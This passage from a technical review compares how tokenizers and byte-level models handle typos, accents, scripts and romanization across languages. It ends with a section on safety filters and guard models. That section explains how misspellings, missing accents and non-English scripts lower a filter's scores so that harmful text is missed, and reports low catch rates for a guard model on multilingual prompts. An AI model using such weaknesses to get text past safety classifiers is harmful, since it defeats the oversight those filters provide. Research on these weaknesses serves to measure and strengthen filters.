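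| Keyboard slips | English | Italian | Chinese | Turkish | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 14 models | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Loss with ByT5 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Average accuracy on clean text | 95% | 81% | 92% | 76% | 78% |

Italian and Chinese now have losses similar to English, and only Turkish and Farsi have larger ones. How much larger the Turkish loss is depends on the measure. The models started with lower accuracy in Turkish, so losing 0.24 of that accuracy is a drop of about 18 percentage points, almost the same as the 17 points lost in English.

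ByT5's tokens are single bytes, so a typo can't change how it splits a word. In Turkish, its loss is about half the average, as expected if changed splits cause much of the damage. In Farsi, its loss matches the average, so something else must explain the damage there.

### Accents, foreign keyboards and Latin letters

| Change | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi with optional vowel marks added | 0.41 | 0.21 (TokenMonster) | 0.60 (Llama 3.2) |
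| Italian with the wrong accent, such as é for è | 0.10 | −0.02 (GPT-2) | 0.30 (Comma) |
| Turkish typed on an English keyboard | 0.16 | −0.04 (TokenMonster) | 0.30 (GPT-2) |
| Italian typed on an English keyboard | 0.18 | 0.09 (GPT-4o) | 0.24 (Comma, Phi-3) |
| Farsi typed on an Arabic keyboard | 0.43 | 0.25 (TokenMonster) | 0.55 (Aya) |
| Farsi in Latin letters | 0.55 | 0.40 (Gemma 2) | 0.68 (Qwen3) |
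| Chinese in Pinyin with tone marks | 0.49 | 0.37 (BLOOM) | 0.57 (mBERT, GPT-4o) |
| Chinese in Pinyin without tone marks | 0.60 | 0.46 (ByT5) | 0.67 (GPT-2, GPT-4o) |
| Traditional instead of simplified Chinese | 0.11 | 0.02 (TokenMonster) | 0.18 (four models) |

The names in brackets refer to the tokenizers, not to the companies' own models. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.

Farsi vowel marks make a text more explicit, yet they lower performance four times as much as a wrong accent in Italian. One reason is that the marks separate letters that the tokenizer would otherwise merge. The word کتاب (*ketab*, "book") has four letters, and writing its first vowel as کِتاب puts an extra code point between the first letter and the second, so any merge that joined those two letters no longer applies. This happens throughout a fully marked text, whereas an Italian accent mistake replaces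 one letter, often at the end of a word. Farsi writers also rarely use the marks, so the models had little chance to learn the marked forms. The byte-level model ByT5 lost 0.42, about the average, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters more here than broken merges.

An Arabic keyboard produces ك and ي where Farsi uses ک and ی. Readers barely notice the difference, but the letters have different code points, so a common Farsi word typed with the Arabic letters can no longer match its token. Omitting the special letters in Turkish is far less damaging. Turkish speakers often type this way online, so the training text may well have included many examples.

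Romanization is the most harmful change in the table and the least like a typo, because it replaces every character. Pinyin without tone marks also spells many different words the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues put spaces between the syllables to make the text easier to split, but the average loss was still 0.60.

### What normalization repairs

Some tokenizers normalize text before splitting it into tokens. XGLM's tokenizer uses a form of normalization called NFKC, which turns full-width, circled and similar decorative letters into ordinary ones. Its loss on such letters was 0.09, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for all the others. XGLM and mBERT also remove or replace invisible zero-width characters.

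NFKC turns ² into 2, so a model can no longer distinguish the two or write ². It does not change upside-down letters, on which XGLM lost 0.87, more than any other model. It also does not merge the Arabic and Farsi letters, and XGLM's loss for Farsi typed on an Arabic keyboard was 0.41, close to the average.

### Tokenizers that held up best

TokenMonster, a 32,000-entry tokenizer that its developer built from English text alone, had the smallest average loss, 0.17. The other 13 tokenizers ranged from 0.22 to 0.27. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster is robust because it gives a word nearly the same tokens wherever it appears, while many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space or capital. TokenMonster also splits accented letters into a plain letter and a mark, so the Turkish ş begins with the same unit as s. This may be why typing Turkish on an English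 keyboard did not hurt its performance.

But TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on clean text, 76% against an average of 84%, so it had less accuracy to lose. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on altered text, about 63% for TokenMonster, 64% for Llama 3.2 and 67% for XGLM. By this estimate, TokenMonster is no more accurate on altered text than the other two.

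Converting a trained model's predictions from tokens to bytes had a similar effect. It reduced the loss of the Gemma 2 version from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 86% to 65%.

Differences among the other 13 tokenizers may be partly due to chance. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version from three sets of starting values and got average losses of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. That range is more than half as wide as the range across the 13 tokenizers. They report that most differences between pairs of models are statistically significant, but such a test can't show whether retraining would change the order. With only 40 basic questions per language, each question accounts for 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

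#### Compression and training text

Fertility, vocabulary size and the other usual measures of compression did not predict robustness. Average fertility over the five languages ranged from 1.5 tokens per word for mBERT to 5.8 for ByT5, but it did not correlate significantly with the losses.

On Turkish spelling mistakes alone, the two tokenizers that cut Turkish most finely, ByT5 and TokenMonster, lost 0.10 and 0.04, while the two that cut it least, XGLM and mBERT, lost 0.32 and 0.41. The "gün sayısı" example would lead one to expect this difference, but the ten tokenizers in between show no clear trend.

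Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on about 100 billion tokens, so models with longer tokens got more text. ByT5 was trained on 100 gigabytes and XGLM on 477. To check whether this mattered, they retrained four of the models on identical text, and the average loss stayed at about 0.24. ByT5 was not one of the four, and it might have done better with more text.

#### Model size

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.2 version at three sizes and conclude that size makes little difference. That holds for the overall average, but not for noise:

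| Parameters | All changes | Noise, English | Noise, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Noise reduced the largest model's performance about half as much as the smallest model's. This difference doesn't show in the overall average because decorative letters, vowel marks and romanization did about as much harm at every model size. Larger models seem better at recognizing misspelled words, but not at reading forms of writing they have rarely encountered.

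### Simulated typos in twelve languages

TokSuite uses small models and easy questions. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on a wider range of tasks. They used 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their program, MULTYPO, imitates the typos people make. It replaces a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard for the text's language, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It puts more typos in longer words and never changes first letters or number words.

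At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos looked natural. In English, they accepted 10 of 15 sentences on average, compared with about 5 when the program ignored the keyboard. The keyboard rules helped in all 12 languages except Arabic. MULTYPO doesn't cover Chinese, because people type Chinese in Pinyin and then choose the characters.

The harm depended heavily on the task. Typos had fairly little effect on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and Qwen's scores barely changed with one typo per ten words. Typos did much more harm on arithmetic word problems, where the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% to 33% with four typos per ten words. Putting more solved examples in the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the drop caused by typos.

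Larger models usually lost less. At one typo per ten words, the loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. Qwen showed no such trend, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%.

The next table shows what percentage of its clean score each family lost at this rate, averaged over tasks. A negative figure means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
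|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training text and a familiar script, and that English is consistently among the best. Gemma's results mostly fit, apart from Greek. Qwen's fit less well, because it lost more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. Gemma and OLMo lost the most in Russian, even though it has plenty of training text.

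The rows also average over different tasks. Greek has no version of MGSM, the arithmetic test on which typos did so much harm, and Bengali is missing from XNLI, the sentence-inference test on which they did little. This alone would make Greek look stronger than Bengali. OLMo's loss in Bengali was small because the model, trained mainly on English, scored only 20.3 on clean Bengali, which left little room for the score to fall.

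Two further tests avoid some of these problems. On 60 competition mathematics problems in five languages, typos generally lowered Qwen3's scores more in Bengali and Russian than in English, German and French, particularly at high typo rates. In translation, typos harmed Gemma's output less when it translated out of English than into it. The typos were in the source text, so the model handled damaged English better than damaged text in other languages.

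### Errors from Wikipedia

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, found the opposite for English. They searched Wikipedia's edit history for corrections that changed one letter of a word, which gave them from 3,300 errors for Hindi to 15,000 for German. They then trained nine models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, on each task and measured how much performance dropped when the test sentences contained these errors.

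On sentence inference, English lost the most. The table averages the seven models that cover all six languages.

| Language | Points lost | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.5 | 14% |
| Spanish | 5.8 | 11% |
| French | 5.1 | 11% |
| German | 4.9 | 13% |
| Turkish | 4.3 | 15% |
| Hindi | 4.0 | 9% |

The share of words changed can't explain this, since it was slightly higher in Turkish than in English, yet Turkish lost only half as many points. The kind of word changed matters more. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues point out that the errors altered about twice as many verbs in English as in Spanish, German or French. English also had 1,646 altered particles, while Spanish had two and French none. Particles include "not", and altering that word can reverse the correct answer.

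Zhao and colleagues note that some of these corrections change the meaning of the text rather than fix a typo, since a one-letter edit can replace one valid word with another. The English result may therefore depend more on which words the errors affected than on how well models read misspelled English. The difference between languages also shrinks in the largest model, mT5 with 13 billion parameters, which lost 5.3 points in English and 5.1 in Hindi.

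Here too, the effect depended on the task. Misspellings lowered most models' scores by less than one point when they classified short spoken commands, perhaps because a command like "play this album" remains clear with one word misspelled.

### Training data or segmentation

Differences between languages could come from how the tokenizer splits misspelled words or from how much text in each language a model was trained on. The studies contain evidence for both.

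TokSuite provides the best evidence that segmentation affects how well models handle altered letters. Its models were trained on the same mix of languages, yet the drop in performance from Turkish spelling mistakes ranged from 0.04 to 0.41. Some of that range is due to chance, but ByT5's good results in Turkish also suggest that segmentation matters.

Results for Bengali suggest that training data affects how well models handle typos. Ghosh and Jyothi noted that Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Bengali almost into single characters, so a typo can't change the segmentation much. If re-segmentation were the main problem, Qwen3 should be robust in Bengali, but its 17.5% loss was the largest in MULTYPO's table. The missing inference task probably explains some of this loss, but it's hard to see how segmentation could explain the rest. A model with less training in a language is less able to work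 out from context what the writer meant.

Altıntaş and colleagues also ran their test on 20 models from other developers, most of which had trained on far more text than their own:

| Average loss | TokSuite's models | Other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, English | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Noise, other languages | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Spelling and grammar, English | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Spelling and grammar, other languages | 0.08 | 0.05 |

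Loss from noise fell by more than half in English but by only about a quarter in the other languages. If these developers trained mainly on English, as is usual, their models were trained on much more misspelled English than misspelled Turkish or Farsi. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Training on text with errors helps models handle them. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on text with wrong characters and tested whether it could identify positive film reviews. With 30% of characters wrong, its accuracy was 74%, compared with 55% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 91%. The gain was smaller for sorting news by topic (from 61% to 66%), and accuracy on clean text fell from 76% to 72%. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained BLOOM to find names in text with errors. After this training, errors lowered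 its score on Spanish by 4.9 points instead of 9.6, but its score on clean Spanish fell by 2 points.

These results suggest that a model can learn to handle the fragments that typos produce if its training data contains enough of them. This makes the effect of the tokenizer hard to separate from the effect of the amount of training data, because a tokenizer that breaks misspelled words into many different fragments also gives the model more to learn. Separating the two would require both TokSuite's models, which share training data but use different tokenizers, and a set of models that share a tokenizer but are trained on different amounts of Turkish. None of these studies includes the second set.

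## Models that read bytes or characters

Tokenizer-free models read bytes, characters or pictures of text instead of entries from a learned vocabulary, so a typo cannot break up a familiar token. The name "tokenizer-free" is slightly misleading. *Bolmo* points out that a model that reads UTF-8 bytes still has a tokenizer, UTF-8 itself, with a vocabulary of 256 values. UTF-8 was not fitted to a mostly English text collection, but it still uses one byte for a Latin letter and three for a Devanagari letter.

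### What each design does with a three-byte letter

The simplest design is a flat byte model, which runs its whole network once for every byte. It reads the Devanagari letter न in three steps, one for each of the bytes E0, A4 and A8. Letters are never merged into larger tokens, but English text becomes about four times as long as it would be in tokens and takes correspondingly more computation. ByT5, an early example, handled Turkish typos well in TokSuite but was only average in Farsi.

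Many later designs shorten the sequence by grouping bytes into patches. A small network called the local encoder reads the bytes and produces one vector per patch. A much larger network processes these vectors, and a second small network, the local decoder, turns the results back into bytes. The designs differ mainly in where they place patch boundaries.

| Design | Example | Where a patch ends | What happens to न |
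|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bytes | ByT5, EvaByte | no patches | three steps of the full network |
| Fixed length | MEGABYTE | after a set number of bytes | a boundary can fall inside the letter |
| Spaces | SpaceByte | at spaces and similar characters | the letter stays with the rest of its word |
| Predictability | BLT | where the next byte is hard to predict | a boundary can fall before its last byte |
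| Learned boundaries | H-Net, Bolmo | where a trained component places one | it depends on the training |
| Rendered text | pixel models | at intervals across an image | the model receives the letter's shape |

Fixed-size patches work badly for three-byte letters because patch boundaries often split them. With eight-byte patches, two out of three boundaries in a run of such letters fall inside a letter.

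BLT, the Byte Latent Transformer, uses a small separate language model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is, and starts a new patch where the uncertainty is high. In English, this often happens at the first letter of a word. In Hindi, the first two bytes hardly vary from letter to letter, so much of the uncertainty is in the third. The same rule could therefore separate the last byte of a letter from the first two.

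H-Net compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and places a boundary where they differ strongly. It learns to place these boundaries along with the rest of the network, without a separate model.

Pixel models draw the text as an image and cut it into patches instead of reading character codes, so a letter's width on the page matters rather than its number of bytes. Such a model could also detect that 江 (river) and 池 (pond) have the same component on the left, which their bytes reflect only because of how Unicode happens to order characters.

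### Building words from their letters

The models in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) split text at spaces. A small encoder turns the bytes of each word into one vector, a large network predicts a vector for the next word, and a small decoder spells out that word. When trained on English, these models scored about as well on most standard tests as token models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters that needed the same amount of computation.

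The hierarchical and token models differed more when the input contained errors. Neitemeier and colleagues shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of the test questions, or put the questions in capitals. The hierarchical models lost less accuracy at every size. With capitals, the token models lost about three times as much. In one example, the models were given "The quick brwon fox". The hierarchical model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and the token model with "-out of the 1980s".

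The hierarchical model also learned a second language more easily. The token model's vocabulary came from English text, and its average token shrank from 4.12 bytes in English to 2.66 in German. The hierarchical model still handled one word at a time, so its further training on German ran 1.9 times as fast as the token model's. It also scored higher in German and retained more of its ability in English. The advantage would probably be smaller against a tokenizer trained partly on German text, as most current models' tokenizers are.

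Splitting at spaces doesn't work for every script. Chinese is usually written without spaces, so a whole sentence would count as one word, and the encoder would have to fit it into one vector. Neitemeier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report promising results with a different rule based on the Unicode standard.

### The same exercises with bytes and with tokens

The clearest evidence on spelling comes from *Byte Language Models*, published in October 2026, which compares flat byte models and token models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. Both kinds were fine-tuned partly on exercises in the style of CUTE, the English test of character skills, so the scores measure how well each kind learns from practice, not what it picks up from ordinary text.

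At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.9% on CUTE and the token model 80.8%. This version of the test includes word tasks and random strings, on which both models do well, so the averages understate the difference on real words:

| 3 billion parameters | Tokens, real words | Tokens, random strings | Bytes, real words | Bytes, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a character | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
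| Delete a character | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Substitute a character | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Swap characters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The token model substituted letters correctly in 94.8% of random strings, so it had learned what the instruction means. It failed on real words, which are more familiar and are cut into longer tokens. Practice alone was not enough for real words at this scale. Increasing the model from 200 million to 3 billion parameters raised substitution accuracy only from 17.2% to 32.0%, while the smallest byte model scored 99.5%.

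The byte models needed more computation for this, because they read about four times as many units. They predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. When a token model ran its text through the same layers four times, most of its disadvantage at equal parameter count disappeared. This suggests that much of the byte models' general advantage comes from using more computation per word.

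The byte models also had two aids that the token models lacked: a training method that covers several bytes at a time early on, and extra vectors for sequences of five to eight bytes. These vectors restore a little of what a vocabulary provides while keeping the individual letters visible.

A flat model also seems to form larger units by itself. When the 1-billion-parameter byte model copied phrases written without spaces, its middle layers attended mainly to a few positions near the ends of words. Its scores hardly changed when seven of its 28 layers processed one vector per chunk of about four bytes on average, without retraining. The same change harmed the token model almost wherever it was applied.

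### Converting a token model to bytes

Training a competitive byte model from scratch means repeating most of the work that went into an existing token model. *Bolmo*, from December 2025, describes a method that needs less training. The method keeps the large network of Olmo 3 7B and adds small networks before and after it to handle the bytes. At first only the new networks train, learning to imitate the token model. Then the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of a typical training run.

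Bolmo's patches imitate Olmo 3's tokens, which is difficult because where a tokenizer ends a token can depend on the text that follows. It may make "Wor" a token in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", and a rule that uses only the text up to the "r" can't get both right. When Bolmo processes a prompt, its boundary predictor therefore also uses the next byte, and it matches the tokenizer more than 99% of the time.

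Small errors in the boundaries can greatly lower a model's scores. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter version, a predictor without this extra byte was right 96% of the time, but the model scored 7.8 on CUTE, compared with 30.8 when it used the tokenizer's own boundaries. The large network had not yet trained with the new parts, so it had not been able to adapt to the errors.

The finished 7-billion-parameter model did much better than Olmo 3 and three earlier byte models:

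| Model | What it reads | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolmo 7B | patches that imitate tokens | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | tokens | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | words built from bytes | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| BLT 7B | patches based on predictability | 52.3 | 46.3 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | flat bytes | 50.8 | 43.8 |

Bolmo scored 16.5 points higher than Olmo 3 on EXECUTE, but switching to bytes added only 2.4 of those points. The rest came from training on a data mix that included English character exercises. Olmo 3 scored 69.2 after training on the same mix.

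The other three byte models scored below Olmo 3 on both tests, even though they receive every letter. *Bolmo* suggests that models learn character skills mainly through scale, and that Olmo 3 probably trained on much more text. The Bolmo model also trained on character exercises. Seeing the letters apparently makes such exercises more effective but does not replace them.

It is less clear why bytes added so little here and so much in *Byte Language Models*. One possible reason is that Bolmo's large network still works on units that resemble the old tokens, and only the small networks around it handle individual bytes. Olmo 3 is also larger than the token models in the other comparison, and larger models learn spelling sooner. The tests differ too, since EXECUTE covers languages in which a token often holds just one character, so reading bytes gives a model less additional information.

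Bolmo is slower than Olmo 3 when its patches are as short as Olmo 3's tokens. It becomes faster at about 6.6 bytes per patch, which developers can reach by training it to merge patches, with some loss of accuracy. A patch of that length holds more than six letters in English but only about two in Hindi.

### Qwen3.8-27B without patches

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues converted a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, also without patches. Its original vocabulary has 248,320 entries, including one for every possible byte. They kept the byte entries and some control symbols, deleted the rest, and continued training on Chinese and English text. The large network kept its design but now runs once per byte.

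The converted model kept most of its general ability. It showed no clear loss on competition mathematics, coding or a broad knowledge test, but it lost about 4.5 points on a Chinese exam. On character tasks, it improved in both languages:

| Without reasoning | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| EXECUTE, English | 76.0 | 83.2 |
| EXECUTE, Chinese | 81.6 | 93.9 |
| Character edits in English EXECUTE | 34.8 | 55.3 |
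| Character edits in Chinese EXECUTE | 73.4 | 95.8 |

The last two rows average the scores for insertion, deletion, substitution and swapping. With reasoning, the two versions scored almost the same on CUTE (89.4 for tokens and 91.2 for bytes). The byte version gets part of the benefit of reasoning without generating hundreds or thousands of extra tokens.

The byte version did surprisingly badly in English. It receives every letter separately, but it swapped letters correctly only 25.0% of the time and inserted them correctly 40.5% of the time. The much smaller byte model in *Byte Language Models* did both almost perfectly after training on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained the byte version on dictionaries, encyclopedia articles and conversations, and mention no similar exercises.

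Chinese words are shorter, which makes edits easier, but a tendency to produce real words may also matter. That tendency seemed to affect mainly token models, but nearly all of this byte model's weights came from one.

#### What the model forgot about Chinese characters

The same conversion weakened the model's knowledge of characters it could now copy and move more reliably.

| Task | Tokens | Bytes | Tokens, with reasoning | Bytes, with reasoning |
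|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the homophone | 96.5 | 57.5 | 99 | 88 |
| Give the pronunciation | 98.0 | 91.5 | 99 | 88 |
| Count the strokes | 63.0 | 47.0 | 69 | 34 |
| Identify the radical | 71.5 | 76.5 | 72 | 64 |
| Simplified to traditional | 77.6 | 79.4 | 80 | 80 |

Before the conversion, 99.4% of Chinese characters reached the model without being split into bytes. The model could therefore attach information about a character to a vector for that character or for a word containing it. Afterwards, it had to connect the same information to a sequence of three bytes.

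The training dictionary gave pronunciations and matched simplified characters with traditional ones, but Zhang and colleagues don't list stroke counts among its contents. This fits the results fairly well, since conversion to traditional characters held up and stroke counting got much worse, but it doesn't explain the homophone score. Of the 85 wrong answers about homophones, 71 were option A, so the model seems to have picked the first option when it couldn't compare the sounds.

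Without reasoning, the byte version identified radicals slightly better than the original. Unicode orders characters by radical, which may have helped, but the byte version did worse than the original with reasoning, so any help from the ordering was weak.

The model could write the characters reliably. When asked to copy 12,126 characters twice, it got one wrong out of 24,252, while the original got three wrong. Copying is easier than choosing freely, though. To write 永 (forever), the model has to produce the bytes E6 B0 B8, and a last byte of A7 would produce 氧 (oxygen) instead. A model that samples its output with some randomness risks this kind of error at every byte.

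Zhang and colleagues saw a multiplication sign turn into a geometric symbol in this way. A filter can block byte sequences that form no character, but it can't detect when a valid character is the wrong one.

#### The cost in speed

Each step takes about as long as before, but it now produces one byte instead of a token. Zhang and colleagues measured both versions on the same graphics processor:

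| Measurement | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters written per second | 33.1 | 7.7 |
| English characters written per second | 115.4 | 24.3 |
| Seconds to start answering a 65,536-byte Chinese prompt | 4.5 | 29.6 |

Switching from Qwen's tokenizer to bytes slowed Chinese output to about a quarter of its former speed and English output to about a fifth. The switch didn't put Chinese at a further disadvantage, because Qwen's tokenizer already used fairly short tokens for Chinese, averaging 1.45 characters per token compared with 5.0 for English.

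A component that needs less compute than the main model can recover some of the speed by predicting several bytes ahead, which the main model then checks together. This should work well for Chinese because the later bytes of a character are often predictable. On other hardware, the main model accepted about 5.7 bytes per check, which made generating a single answer roughly 3.3 times as fast. The same speedup would bring Chinese output back to 70% or 80% of the original speed, but less when the system serves many users at once.

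In a simulation on several English text collections, *Byte Language Models* found that byte and token models accepted almost the same amount of guessed text per check (about 9.5 bytes). Guessing ahead could therefore remove much of byte models' delay in writing text, but not the extra work of reading a long prompt.

### Whether bytes treat languages equally

UTF-8 can represent every language, so a byte model can encode any letter, but the length of text in bytes still varies by language. Words in EXECUTE average about 4 bytes in English, 4.5 in Chinese and 11 in Amharic.

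*The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) compared text lengths in 17 languages written in Brahmic scripts, a family that includes Devanagari, Thai and Khmer. Qwen3's tokenizer splits text in most of these languages into especially small pieces. The table also includes Bwen-8B, a version of Qwen3 8B converted by Bolmo's method.

| Units per code point | 17 languages | English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
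| Qwen3 tokens | 1.28 | 0.21 | 6.10 |
| Bwen-8B patches | 1.27 | 0.21 | 6.19 |
| Qwen3 tokens after removing cuts inside graphemes | 0.47 | 0.21 | 2.25 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 2.71 | 1.00 | 2.71 |

Moving from tokens to bytes reduces the ratio from 6.10 to 2.71, mainly because English text gets longer. English needs almost five times as many units as before, while the 17 other languages need about twice as many. A flat model therefore needs more compute for every language.

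Patches could reduce the computation, but Bwen-8B's patches preserve the tokenizer's inequality between languages almost exactly. Its boundary predictor learned to imitate Qwen3's tokenizer, including its poor splits. Across 22 languages, the tokenizer splits 99.9% of the graphemes that have more than one code point, and Bwen-8B splits 99.5% of them. A Hindi consonant and its vowel sign therefore usually end up in different patches, even though the model no longer has a token vocabulary.

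Changing a letter can also shift patch boundaries, as it does with tokens. Kim replaced either a base letter or an attached mark in 3,400 test sentences, keeping the number of bytes and the grapheme boundaries the same. At least one of the two replacements changed Bwen-8B's number of patches in 52.5% of the sentences. A model that reads bytes and then groups them may therefore still segment a misspelled word differently.

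#### Languages missing from the conversion

A byte model also has to learn what the byte sequences mean in each language. During the Qwen conversion, prediction of English text returned to its original level within 100 training steps, while prediction of Chinese text took most of the training to recover. Partway through, the model couldn't translate any of 12 English technical terms into Chinese, but it translated all 12 after training on encyclopedia text.

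Zhang and colleagues then tested 22 languages, most of which were absent from the additional training. The byte model copied a sentence correctly in all 22, so it could handle their bytes. But without reasoning, it answered a question about a capital city correctly in only 13 languages, while the original model did so in all 22. In Hindi, it gave the capital of India as "Hindi".

The byte model still wrote usable text in 11 languages, including Russian, Japanese, Arabic and Turkish, according to an automatic check of its translations and answers. Its writing broke down in Korean, Greek, Persian, Thai and the Indic languages, among others. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the training data. The contrast between Arabic and Persian gives this explanation some support, because the two languages share most of their script. But the test had only three items per language, and it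 did not show how the model would have performed with a balanced training mix.

### Putting the informative byte first

Bolmo's boundary predictor looks one byte ahead, which is enough to identify the next letter in English but gives very little information in Hindi. Hindi letters take three bytes each, and the first byte contains only the top four bits of the code point, which characters with nearby code points share.

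Kim tested an encoding that avoids this problem. It keeps UTF-8 for characters of one or two bytes but stores three-byte characters in UTF-16, another Unicode encoding, which needs only two bytes for them. It also puts the less significant byte first, because that byte distinguishes the letters within a script. The table shows two characters that could come after a Hindi consonant:

| Next character | Code point | UTF-8 | UTF-16, low byte first |
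|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel sign ि | U+093F | E0 A4 BF | 3F 09 |
| Letter म | U+092E | E0 A4 AE | 2E 09 |

The vowel sign belongs to the same grapheme as the consonant, so no boundary should separate them, but the letter म starts a new grapheme. With UTF-8, a predictor that looks one byte ahead gets E0 in both cases. With the other encoding, it gets 3F for the vowel sign and 2E for म.

Kim trained small boundary predictors on the 17 languages and measured how often they wrongly predicted whether a grapheme had ended. Each figure is the average of the rates of missed boundaries and false boundaries.

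| Encoding | One byte ahead | Two bytes ahead | Three bytes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 8.76% | 6.37% | 0.20% |
| UTF-16-based, low byte first | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| UTF-16-based, high byte first | 8.62% | 0.18% | 0.20% |

The two UTF-16-based versions have the same length, so the difference between them when the boundary predictor looks one byte ahead comes from byte order. UTF-8 works almost as well once the predictor can look three bytes ahead. A developer could therefore keep UTF-8 and let the predictor look further ahead, which would solve this problem without shortening the text.

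The encoding also made a tokenizer's cuts easier to learn after Kim had removed those inside graphemes. When the predictor could see one byte ahead, the encoding reduced its errors per 1,000 code points from 67.2 to 0.3 in Hindi, from 54.4 to 14.7 in Korean and from 159.9 to 103.5 in Chinese. Even when it could see the whole next character, the predictor still made about 89 errors per 1,000 code points in Chinese. Deciding which Chinese characters belong together often takes more context than one character.

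The new encoding is 31.6% shorter than UTF-8 across the 17 languages, which reduces their length per code point from 2.71 to 1.86 times that of English. It encodes an Odia text in 248,774 units, compared with 267,893 tokens for Qwen3's tokenizer. It does not shorten Cyrillic or Arabic letters, because they already take two bytes each in UTF-8.

Kim trained only boundary predictors, not complete language models, so it remains unknown whether better boundaries would improve spelling or resistance to typos. An improvement is plausible, because in the earlier test with Bolmo's boundaries, the CUTE score fell greatly when only a few percent of the boundaries were wrong.

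An encoding that maps each character to bytes still needs many bytes for a long word. MYTE, which Limisiewicz and colleagues proposed in 2024, bases its byte codes on morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. *Bolmo* mentions MYTE and Land and Arnett's script-aware encoding as promising alternatives to UTF-8, although Bolmo itself still uses UTF-8.

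## Safety filters that read tokens

Websites and chatbots use safety filters to catch harmful text. A toxicity classifier scores comments for insults and other abuse, while a prompt-safety classifier, or guard model, checks what users ask a language model to do. Most current filters are themselves language models, so altered letters affect them much as they affect other models. A filter can fail by letting harmful text through or by blocking someone who has written nothing harmful.

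### From text to verdict

A filter typically starts by normalizing the text, for example by removing invisible characters. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, and a model combines their vectors into a representation of the whole message. A final layer turns this representation into a score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags the message if the score reaches a threshold the operator sets. Guard models based on chat models usually write a word such as "unsafe" instead.

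Suppose two players have agreed to pause a chess game, and a filter has to flag messages that ask to resume it. The scores are invented:

| Message | Should the filter flag it? | Invented score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| resume the game | yes | 0.91 | flagged |
| resmue the game | yes | 0.34 | missed |
| here is my résumé | no | 0.12 | passed |
| here is my resume | no | 0.57 | false alarm |

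The typo in "resmue" breaks up a token that the filter has learned to recognize, so the score drops. In the last row, the missing accents turn a harmless word into the one the filter looks for. No threshold classifies all four messages correctly, because the harmless message in the last row scores higher than the misspelled request. Correcting the typo would fix the second row. Stripping accents during normalization would add another false alarm, because the third message would become identical to the fourth.

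Many evaluations report only F1 scores, which don't distinguish missed harm from false alarms. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on sexism in Arabic dialects, reports that models with similar F1 scores can fail in opposite ways. GPT-5.6 Terra could flag neutral debate about gender roles or religious discussion of modesty as sexist, while smaller classifiers trained for the task could miss sexism phrased as a compliment or as a rule for women.

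### One request in two scripts

Guard models often miss harmful text in languages other than English. In *SingGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the harmful prompts in one multilingual test set and 29% in another, although over 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

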